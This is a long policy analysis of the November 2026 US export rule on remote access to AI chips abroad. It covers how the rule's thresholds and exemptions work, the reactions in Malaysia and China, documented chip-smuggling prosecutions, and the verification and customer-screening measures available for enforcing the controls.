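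Most large cloud companies run their sites in roughly this way, so they may have to count Chinese customers across a whole region. Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. It also says companies should send BIS comments on the threshold and on how the total is calculated.

A Chinese developer could instead rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. It could not easily train one large model on all 7,000, because the chips would need fast links between sites to exchange results. It could use them to run separate experiments, run finished models, or generate text to train another model, since these tasks need little communication between sites. If the developer connected the ten clusters with its own software, BIS might consider them linked, but each provider would see only its own 700 chips and would probably lack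 the knowledge that triggers the license requirement.

The published descriptions also leave some doubt about whether the computing power of several Chinese customers at one site is counted together. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for "companies". A cautious provider would add up the computing power of, for example, ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each, which would together exceed the threshold although none would come close alone.

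### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which video a social media app plays next. It reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on such systems. A data center in Osaka could presumably supply ByteDance with 5,000 H100s without a license if they were used for choosing videos.

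The chips used for recommender systems can also train language models, and some newer recommender systems use much the same type of neural network. A provider cannot tell which of the two a customer is working on just by seeing that 5,000 chips are busy. The exception therefore depends on the customer's promises and on how well the provider can check them. BIS could have exempted weaker chips instead, which would have been easier to verify but would have blocked more harmless business.

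### Five countries with a license requirement of their own

Under the second new requirement, a seller needs a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS said that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there are more likely to end up with someone the United States did not approve. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

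The requirement has no threshold like the one in § 744.24, so it can apply to a Malaysian bank that wants a single server. It does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, though the seller must then report the transaction. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in all five countries. BIS may trust American companies more because it can investigate and fine them more easily, but an honest Malaysian operator cannot earn the same treatment by protecting its chips better.

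The exclusion covers only the requirement for the five countries. An American company in Malaysia is still subject to § 744.24 if it wants to rent large numbers of chips to Alibaba. The table shows how the two requirements combine for a delivery of 1,000 H100s that the operator will rent to the customers listed.

| Operator and site | Customers | Five-country requirement | § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
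| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Local banks | License | No license |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Alibaba, for training models | License | License |
| American company in Malaysia | Local banks | Report only | No license |
| American company in Malaysia | Alibaba, for training models | Report only | License |
| Japanese company in Japan | Tencent, for training models | Not applicable | License |
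| Japanese company in Japan | ByteDance, for recommending videos | Not applicable | No license |
| American company in Texas | Tencent, for training models | Not applicable | No license |

BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions are an unusual threat in an export rule. They could cost a country like Malaysia, which sells a great deal to the United States, far more than losing some data centers.

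### When the rule took effect

BIS dated its press release November 15, put the rule on public display on November 16 and published it in the Federal Register on November 19, the day it took effect. Since then, sellers have needed a license for any new shipment that meets the conditions. Morrison Foerster says some shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

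Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold before publication have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain the license they need to continue. A service that began on November 20 has no grace period, and an operator that adds chips to an older service needs a license for the new chips immediately.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales and that the affected data centers are in countries under US arms embargo. In the text of the requirement, however, the 90 days apply to existing computing services, and the data centers can be anywhere abroad if their customers come from Macau or an embargoed country.

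Operators must have the license by the deadline, not just have applied for it. Under a 1995 executive order, officials have 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, so an operator that applied in December could still be waiting in late February.

### Easier to rent than to buy

BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case. A German cloud company that wanted to buy 1,000 H100s and rent them all to Alibaba would get this review, whereas Alibaba's German subsidiary would face a presumption of denial if it wanted to buy the same chips. BIS kept that presumption for such buyers in its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026).

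One argument for the difference is that the German company can cut Alibaba off, keep records and refuse certain uses, and BIS can write such duties into the license. But BIS presented the rule as a way of "further aligning" remote access with the controls on physical shipments, and the two still differ widely on this point. The rule's effect will depend largely on how many licenses BIS grants, and the H200 approvals earlier in 2026 show that BIS can be generous when it reviews applications case by case.

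### A control on chips that also reaches services

BIS called § 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls". A seller already needed a license to ship chips for a company headquartered in China, and now it also needs one to ship them to someone who will rent them to such a company. The legal basis for new shipments is conventional, because BIS has long required licenses for goods that will serve a forbidden purpose, and § 744.24 adds another such purpose.

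The rule also covers later changes of use. If the Osaka operator buys its H100s to serve Japanese hospitals and a year later wants to rent them to Tencent, BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, as in its May 2025 warning, even though the chips stay where they are. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must first obtain a license, even if they had no part in the original sale. The 2025 warning concerned only weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, whereas § 744.24 also covers ordinary commercial training.

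For an operator outside the United States, this comes close to a license requirement for the service. The operator cannot accept a large Chinese customer without BIS's permission, even if it buys nothing new. It could object that it still uses its chips to rent out computing power and that only the customer has changed. BIS would answer that § 744.24 makes large-scale service to Chinese companies a separate end use. BIS probably has the power to take this position, since Congress gave it wide authority over how foreigners use controlled goods, but the position reads "transfer" much more broadly than the word's ordinary meaning.

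*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that BIS has "materially" narrowed its position that remote access is not an export, but has not entirely overturned it. The position still applies most clearly to chips inside the United States. Moving a chip from California to Texas is not an export, bringing one to Texas from Taiwan is an import, and an in-country transfer can only take place within a foreign country. An American company that rents 15,000 B200s in Texas to Tencent therefore needs no license under § 744.24.

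Requiring a license for foreign data centers but not for ordinary commercial rentals in the US is hard to defend as security policy. The US government can inspect a data center in Texas more easily than one in Osaka, but Tencent could train the same model in either. The difference comes from the law BIS had to work with. In *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins described a gap that many people perceived in BIS's powers over remote access, which had helped the bill pass the House. BIS found a way around the gap for foreign data centers, but it would probably need the bill, or similar language in the defense bill, to restrict ordinary commercial rentals in the US.

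### Chips that were already in use

Existing services abroad are the most difficult case. If Tencent was already using its B200s in Japan on November 18, continuing to use them the next day involved no export, reexport or transfer. BIS nevertheless told operators in this position to obtain a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".

BIS warned of restrictions on what the operator can buy later, whereas a company that exports without a required license normally faces fines or prosecution. BIS can impose these restrictions without proving that continuing an old service broke the law. The threat should work well against a growing cloud company that needs each new generation of Nvidia chips, but it will have less effect on an operator that has all the chips it wants and a long contract with a Chinese customer.

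BIS also made claims about whether such deployments had been lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". The claims matter because General Prohibition Ten, which BIS also invoked against Huawei's chips, applies to anyone who knowingly uses an illegally supplied item. If the original deliveries to the Japanese provider needed a license, the provider could be breaking the rules by keeping the chips running, regardless of what happens in February.

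The strongest argument for BIS's position is probably the wording of the headquarters test. BIS said in its May 2026 guidance that a license is required when chips are "for" entities headquartered in China. If a provider ordered 15,000 B200s only because Tencent had agreed to rent them, the chips were arguably for Tencent from the start.

The objection is that BIS had told the industry something different for years. Its 2009 opinion treated the rental of computing power as a service outside the regulations, and in 2023 it asked for comments on whether to regulate such rentals, which it would have had little reason to do if they already needed a license. Wiley writes that before November 2026 US export controls "did not bar data centers from providing remote access" to places where the chips could not go without a license. The objection seems the better argument when the provider owned and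 controlled the chips, as in an ordinary rental. It is weaker when the provider was a shell company and the Chinese customer had chosen, paid for and managed the hardware.

### A BIS rule that BIS did not write

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy, had ordered the rule and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Other departments routinely comment on export rules, but BIS normally drafts them and presents them as its own.

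Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the Commerce Department was completing the rule and that the rule could help the department answer its critics. BIS did not explain why it then said that others had written the rule. It may have wanted to give them credit, or to make clear whose idea the rule was. The statement is unlikely to affect the rule's legal force, since Commerce issued the rule under its own powers. But it could matter in practice, because exporters usually take their questions to the officials who wrote a rule, and BIS still has to interpret this one and decide the license applications.

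The public had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. Johnson notes that Commerce relied on the 2018 Act to skip that step, which may explain some of the questions the 132-page text leaves unanswered, such as how to count several customers at one site.

### Reactions in Malaysia and China

Malaysia had the most at stake. It had attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply and that the rules would give investors "clear direction". But he also said Malaysia would ask the United States to clarify the licensing process and the treatment of services to third parties. He promised to inform all 117 approved data center projects once he knew the requirements.

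Johari did not accept that Malaysia was a channel for smuggling, and said the government had received no evidence that tenants had reexported chips in violation of US rules. But on November 12, before the announcement, he had said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

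On November 24 the United States put the Singaporean company Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List, three of them listed under Malaysia. The Malaysian government told data center operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. The New York Times reported that one of the three, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center (cited in Tan Ai Leng, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). If the report is right, the arrangement was close to the kind that now requires a license under § 744.24.

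Investors reacted quickly, and shares in one supplier, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19 percent on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). But many financing deals had already stalled because lenders were worried about the smuggling investigations and expected new restrictions. In *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), published three days before the rule was announced, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers were on hold.

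Estimates of the lasting damage vary. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that capital had "become more selective" but had not left, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers would have the most trouble raising money. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project, now in Shanghai, thought that up to half of the contracted future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand, half of it for Chinese clients.

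The second estimate probably overstates the loss, because some of those clients want the capacity for online shopping and social media, and other customers could take over part of the rest. American companies are also well placed to expand. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore.

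China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Renting abroad had been the main lawful way for Chinese companies to use the most advanced American chips, but large rentals for training in foreign data centers now also need American permission.

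## Enforcing controls on chips: smuggling, front companies and inspections

A license requirement does little to deter sellers who don't expect to be caught. In October 2026, a single eight-chip H200 server sold for over $800,000 in mainland China, so one successful shipment could be very profitable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to detect illegal shipments with a small staff, and it relies heavily on sellers to check their own customers.

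### How BIS finds a violation

The seller makes the first check by comparing the buyer's name with the Entity List, asking who will use the chips and looking for red flags. In May 2025 BIS published red flags for AI chips, including a customer that had never bought such chips before October 2022 and a data center that could not show it had enough power and cooling. The power test is useful because a site's power supply is hard to fake. A thousand eight-chip H100 servers draw about 10 megawatts, so a customer who orders that many for a site with a 2-megawatt supply probably plans to send most of them elsewhere.

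Each seller usually knows only the next buyer. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who sell finished machines to resellers or cloud companies, who may sell them again. Every company in the chain can do a reasonable check on its buyer and still fail to identify the final customer.

BIS makes its own end-use checks before it grants a license or after delivery. An officer visits the site, counts the machines and compares them with the shipping records, which requires the host government's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, if the government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List. After another 60 days, it can start moving the company to the Entity List.

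Companies also report themselves, partly because BIS reduces penalties for those that do. *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the mention of this procedure in BIS's May 2026 guidance may signal closer enforcement, and suggests that sellers review past deals.

### Penalties

For each violation, BIS can impose an administrative penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $374,474 after the January 2025 inflation adjustment, so the maximum for a $400,000 server is $800,000. BIS generally doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to break the law. However, some license requirements, including the headquarters test, depend on the seller's knowledge, so a seller whom a customer has thoroughly deceived may not have committed a violation.

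BIS can also ban a company from receiving American goods, which may hurt a foreign cloud provider more than a fine. BIS often settles for much less than the maximum fine. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, then BIS's largest such penalty, for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of drives. The maximum, twice the value of the sales, would have been about $2.2 billion.

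Criminal cases go to the Justice Department, which must prove that the defendant acted willfully. The maximum penalty for each violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors often add charges of smuggling or conspiracy.

### A dozen officers abroad

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025 and fewer than 600 employees, who handled all controlled goods. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026. About a dozen export control officers worked abroad, and in 2025 one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer would have had to inspect more than two data centers a week to visit each of Malaysia's 117 once a year.

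BIS made about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2023, on goods of all kinds. Nvidia alone sells millions of data center chips a year. BIS can inspect only a small share of them, so it needs good information about which sites to visit.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has a reliable count of the restricted chips that have reached China. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (October 2023) put the number already there at 40,000 to 50,000 but did not explain the basis for that figure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made a more careful estimate for 2024, using reports of smuggling and assumptions about how much goes unreported. For part of 2025, the Financial Times examined sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people involved in the trade.

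| Period | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2023 (CSIS) | 40,000 to 50,000 chips | No published method |
| 2024 (CNAS) | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 | Very wide range |
| Three months from spring 2025 (Financial Times) | At least $1 billion worth | A minimum, in dollars |

The newspaper found that a server with eight B200s cost about $490,000 in China. If the whole $1 billion had been spent on these servers, it would have bought about 16,000 chips, a rate of about 65,000 a year. The annual figure is within the CNAS range for the year before, though a B200 is more than twice as powerful as an H100.

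Procurement records are another kind of evidence. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) uses them to show that restricted institutions had obtained Nvidia chips. Such records are good evidence that chips arrived, but they miss private buyers and seldom show the route the chips took.

Some large figures cover sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries rather than smuggling. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone to these subsidiaries in the year before the May 2026 guidance. Many sellers may have thought the sales were lawful, and the chips did not necessarily enter China.

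The median CNAS estimate of smuggled chips is less than a sixth of the 879,868 chips that BIS approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of the approved chips had arrived, licensing decisions would have mattered far more than smuggling, but few did, so smugglers may still have been a major source of advanced chips inside China. The high prices of late 2026 suggest that smugglers could not meet demand.

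### Operation Gatekeeper

The clearest proven case is from Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Justice Department traced more than $50 million of the funding to China and seized over $50 million in chips and cash in the wider operation. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

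Export declarations failed in this case because exporters fill them in themselves. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods, and a customs officer who reads only the papers has no reason to open the box. Prosecutors also accused two other businessmen of taking part in related schemes and said workers had put a fake brand name on Nvidia chips.

The department announced the case on December 8, 2025, the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Trump's statement did not excuse Hsu, who had no license, but it made it harder for the government to argue that any H200 in China was a grave danger.

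### Dummy servers

Prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case in March 2026, charging Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked for the company; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The three allegedly conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Farrell (2026) in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*.

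The indictment alleges false documents, a pass-through company that hid the real customers, and dummy servers staged for inspectors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the real servers had already gone to China when inspectors saw the replicas. If this is true, inspectors at the right address would still have had to switch the machines on or open them to discover that they were fake.

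The $2.5 billion figure may cover everything the men allegedly conspired to sell, including servers that never reached China. In the same announcement, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" diverted to Chinese customers. If fewer than 1,000 servers accounted for the full $2.5 billion, each would have cost more than $2.5 million, several times the price of an eight-chip machine.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, to the case. They allege that he used his companies to hide orders for Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company, and for customers in China. Some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Farrell reports an allegation that Liaw had a broker use a Japanese front company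 to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed. Some of the servers contained Blackwell chips.

Liaw, Chang and Shao are each charged with three counts of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty in April and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives. Sun first pleaded not guilty but signed a plea agreement in September, which could give prosecutors an inside witness. No court has ruled on the charges against the other three.

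### Fraud charges in Singapore

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, valued the servers at about $390 million. Dell and Super Micro had supplied them to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Shanmugam said he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

The men allegedly lied to the suppliers, who relied on the customer's own statement about who would use the servers. Singapore does not consider itself obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier is a crime under its own law, so prosecutors don't have to prove that any chip reached China. The court postponed the case several times in 2025 while the police gathered evidence.

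### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed over suspected chip smuggling in late 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Singapore opened its own inquiry into possible corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. Neither investigation has led to a public finding. Megaspeed denied any violation. In December 2025 it said that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers.

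An inspection can establish that particular servers were at a site on a given day, but it reveals less about servers the company never recorded there. The dummy servers alleged in New York are another reason not to treat a passed inspection as conclusive.

Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At $50,000 a chip, that would be almost 16,000 chips. Both can be true if the chips came through server makers or resellers, but then Nvidia's ban did little to keep its chips from Megaspeed.

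The case reached Nvidia's leadership in November 2026. The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies suspected Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of working for China, and that she had been in a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They are not related. Beijing denied the spying allegation. According to *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship and resigned on November 12 after reports of a second one, with an executive who worked under him. He was chief executive again by December 3, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

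Nvidia had called the claims about Megaspeed "thoroughly investigated and debunked", and Huang had long said there was no evidence of diversion. Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) reports that he told House investigators on December 1 that some chips had been diverted to China. But ANI's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026) reports that he then said Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to China and Megaspeed was not diverting any.

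*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang said at a Senate hearing on December 3, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", while maintaining that Nvidia had followed the rules. Both statements can be true, because other companies may have done the smuggling. His statement about Megaspeed conflicts with the indictment prosecutors unsealed five days later.

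Huang says Nvidia did not know. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters Commerce sent the company. The letters could matter legally, because a specific warning about a customer would make it harder for Nvidia to claim ignorance.

The December indictment charges nobody at Nvidia. It refers to a Megaspeed executive, "Owner-1", whose career matches Alice Huang's, according to Farrell. The executive allegedly kept a leading role after stepping down as managing director in 2023. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia's lawyer had told a White House official that Alice Huang was less important at Megaspeed than she claimed. Prosecutors are investigating her but have not charged her. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November, which required only reasonable cause to believe that the company posed a risk.

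### Who owns the buyer

Someone who wants to hide a restricted customer can register a new company. Traditionally, a BIS restriction on a listed company did not automatically cover its legally separate subsidiaries, so BIS had to find each one and add it to the list. That usually takes longer than registering another company.

BIS changed this with its affiliates rule of September 2025. A foreign company became subject to the same restrictions as its listed owners if together they held at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. Two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 25 percent would therefore bring a business under the rule. If a listed company owned 60 percent of a second company, which owned 60 percent of a third, the rule covered both the second and the third.

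Sellers who knew that a buyer had a listed owner had to find out the size of the stake. If they could not, they needed a license or an applicable exception. This put more of the burden on sellers, who may struggle to get reliable ownership records from places with secretive company registers. A listed company could also avoid the rule by cutting its stake to 49 percent or using a friendly shareholder. The rule would not have stopped TSMC's sales to Sophgo unless Huawei or another listed company had owned half of Sophgo.

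The affiliates rule adds less for the most powerful chips, because the headquarters test already covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries. It matters more for weaker chips, gaming cards and ordinary servers, which sellers can often ship to an unlisted subsidiary without a license.

After China retaliated with its rare earth restrictions, the two countries agreed on a trade truce, and BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from November 10, 2025. Just before the year ran out, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Because the rule was suspended, BIS had to name the six related entities individually when it listed Megaspeed that month, and any subsidiary it missed remained outside the listing.

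### Measuring where a chip is

Engineers have proposed making chips prove their approximate location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later, the signal has traveled both ways in that time, so the chip is at most about 400 kilometers away. That fits a data center in southern Malaysia. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds by fiber, or 25 at the full speed of light.

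A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make a chip in Shanghai seem close to Singapore. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so a cheap computer in Malaysia can't answer in its place unless someone extracts the key. Dummy servers would fail this test because they contain no genuine chips to sign the reply.

The method needs trusted servers near the chips, and the results can be ambiguous close to a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a check that locates a chip only to within 400 kilometers could not show which country a chip there was in. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or disconnected from the internet. Even a perfect location check cannot identify the user. If a Malaysian data center rents its chips to Alibaba, the check will correctly place them in Malaysia. BIS would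 mainly gain a cheap way to choose which sites its few officers should visit.

Nvidia developed optional location-checking software in 2025 but opposed mandatory "kill switches" and backdoors, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A location check doesn't require the ability to turn a chip off, but foreign buyers can't easily confirm that a chip lacks that ability. Nvidia therefore has reason to worry about losing their trust, and suspicion of American chips also helps Huawei. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20. Nvidia denied building any backdoors into the chip.

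### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

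The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to help show whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination. It could be a physical check, such as a periodic audit, and the department would choose which methods to accept.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company with advance notice could move evidence before the auditors arrived. The alleged dummy servers make this a serious concern. The bill also limits the department to techniques feasible on the day it is enacted, so companies could oppose a technique by claiming it is not ready. Nvidia's existing software would weaken that argument.

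The annual defense bill includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on December 9, before final votes in both chambers, as Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports. If the final law keeps the committee's one-year deadline, the Commerce Department could wait until late 2027 to require any checks, and chips already abroad would not be subject to them until someone reexported or transferred the chips.

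## Enforcing limits on cloud computing: knowing the customer and the workload

Location checks and site visits are little help in enforcing § 744.24, the November 2026 license requirement for data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. An inspector who visited the Japanese site where Tencent rents its B200s would find the right number of genuine chips but could not tell whose workloads they were running.

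A cloud customer can start using a thousand chips in the morning and give them up in the evening. No hardware is shipped, so the evidence is in the provider's contracts, bills and computer logs rather than in the invoices and freight records that a smuggled server leaves behind. Since § 744.24 applies only to data centers outside the United States, those records usually belong to a private company abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depends on that company to identify its customer and determine how much computing power the customer uses. If the customer claims the exception for recommender systems, the company also has to know what the chips are running.

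### Checking the customer

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that chip exporters' know-your-customer (KYC) checks mostly consist of collecting documents. For risky buyers, they propose that the seller also collect the names of directors and major shareholders, each owner's percentage stake and the intended use of the chips. Commercial software would then search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. A cloud provider could check its tenants the same way, but the software will miss any owner who doesn't appear in the filings.

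Avellar and Grunewald treat these checks as a way to screen buyers before a sale, not to monitor them afterwards. That limitation matters more for rentals, which last for months. A Singaporean start-up that passes in January may have a Chinese parent by June, or may give its passwords to engineers in Shanghai. The provider can repeat the ownership check and look at where users log in from, though a customer can disguise its location by routing traffic through another country.

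Resellers can make it harder for an operator to know who uses its chips. Suppose an operator in Osaka rents 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore that has 40 customers. The operator knows how many chips it has rented out, but only the reseller knows the customers' names, and it has a good commercial reason to keep them from a company that could poach its business. Because § 744.24 covers indirect access, the operator needs a contract that requires the reseller to disclose the names. The operator can't protect itself by not asking, since BIS guidance tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by having sales staff discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product.

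### What banks have achieved

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks have a more mixed record in finance than *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests. The paper proposes identity checks for large cloud customers as a natural extension of KYC's "success in finance". For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed firms in more than 180 countries that set up companies for a fee. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. A Chinese developer that wanted a front company would turn to the same kind of firm.

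Banks with large compliance departments have also failed to monitor transactions properly. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that its automated system had left 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored for about six years. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That figure reflects police work as well as bank checks, and it leaves out the criminals the checks deterred.

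Cloud providers have an advantage over banks in that few of their customers are large enough to matter. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, renting the 758 H100s that reach the threshold of § 744.24 costs about $13 million a year, so a provider can afford to investigate anyone who wants that many. But American banks must report suspicious transactions to a central office in the Treasury, and the law lets them warn one another about suspected launderers. Cloud providers have no equivalent system, so a customer that one provider rejects can try another.

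### Metering the customer's use

Finding out how much a customer uses should be easier, because the provider bills for it, but usage has to be measured the way the rule measures it. A customer that uses 3,000 H100s for six hours every night averages 750 over the day, just under the threshold, but its peak is about four times the threshold. BIS counts the computing power to which customers have access, so the threshold presumably applies to the peak. An auditor who received only monthly totals would miss that peak.

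No cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer rents from other providers. The table shows the combined total for a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. The last column gives the time those chips would need for a training run as large as the one for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, assuming they run at 40 percent of peak speed and nothing is lost by splitting the work.

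| Providers | H100s in total | Share of the threshold | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 0.9 | more than four years |
| 5 | 3,500 | 4.6 | about ten months |
| 10 | 7,000 | 9.2 | about five months |
| 20 | 14,000 | 18.5 | about eleven weeks |

Slow connections between the sites would add to these times, but with newer training methods the sites exchange results much less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

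A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, one copy takes:

140 × 8 ÷ 10 = 112 seconds

If each site sends its changes and then receives the combined result, it spends under four minutes of every 38 communicating, or about a tenth of its time. Synchronizing so rarely can also make the model learn less from each operation. A developer that could not lawfully rent 7,000 chips in one place might well accept both drawbacks.

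*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines a much harder case, in which a developer tries to train a model like the largest Llama 3.1 on scattered groups of at most 16 H100 equivalents, joined by home internet connections. That limit comes from the most restrictive proposal in the literature. BIS's threshold is 47 times as high, so a customer staying below it needs far fewer sites and can use commercial data centers with much better connections.

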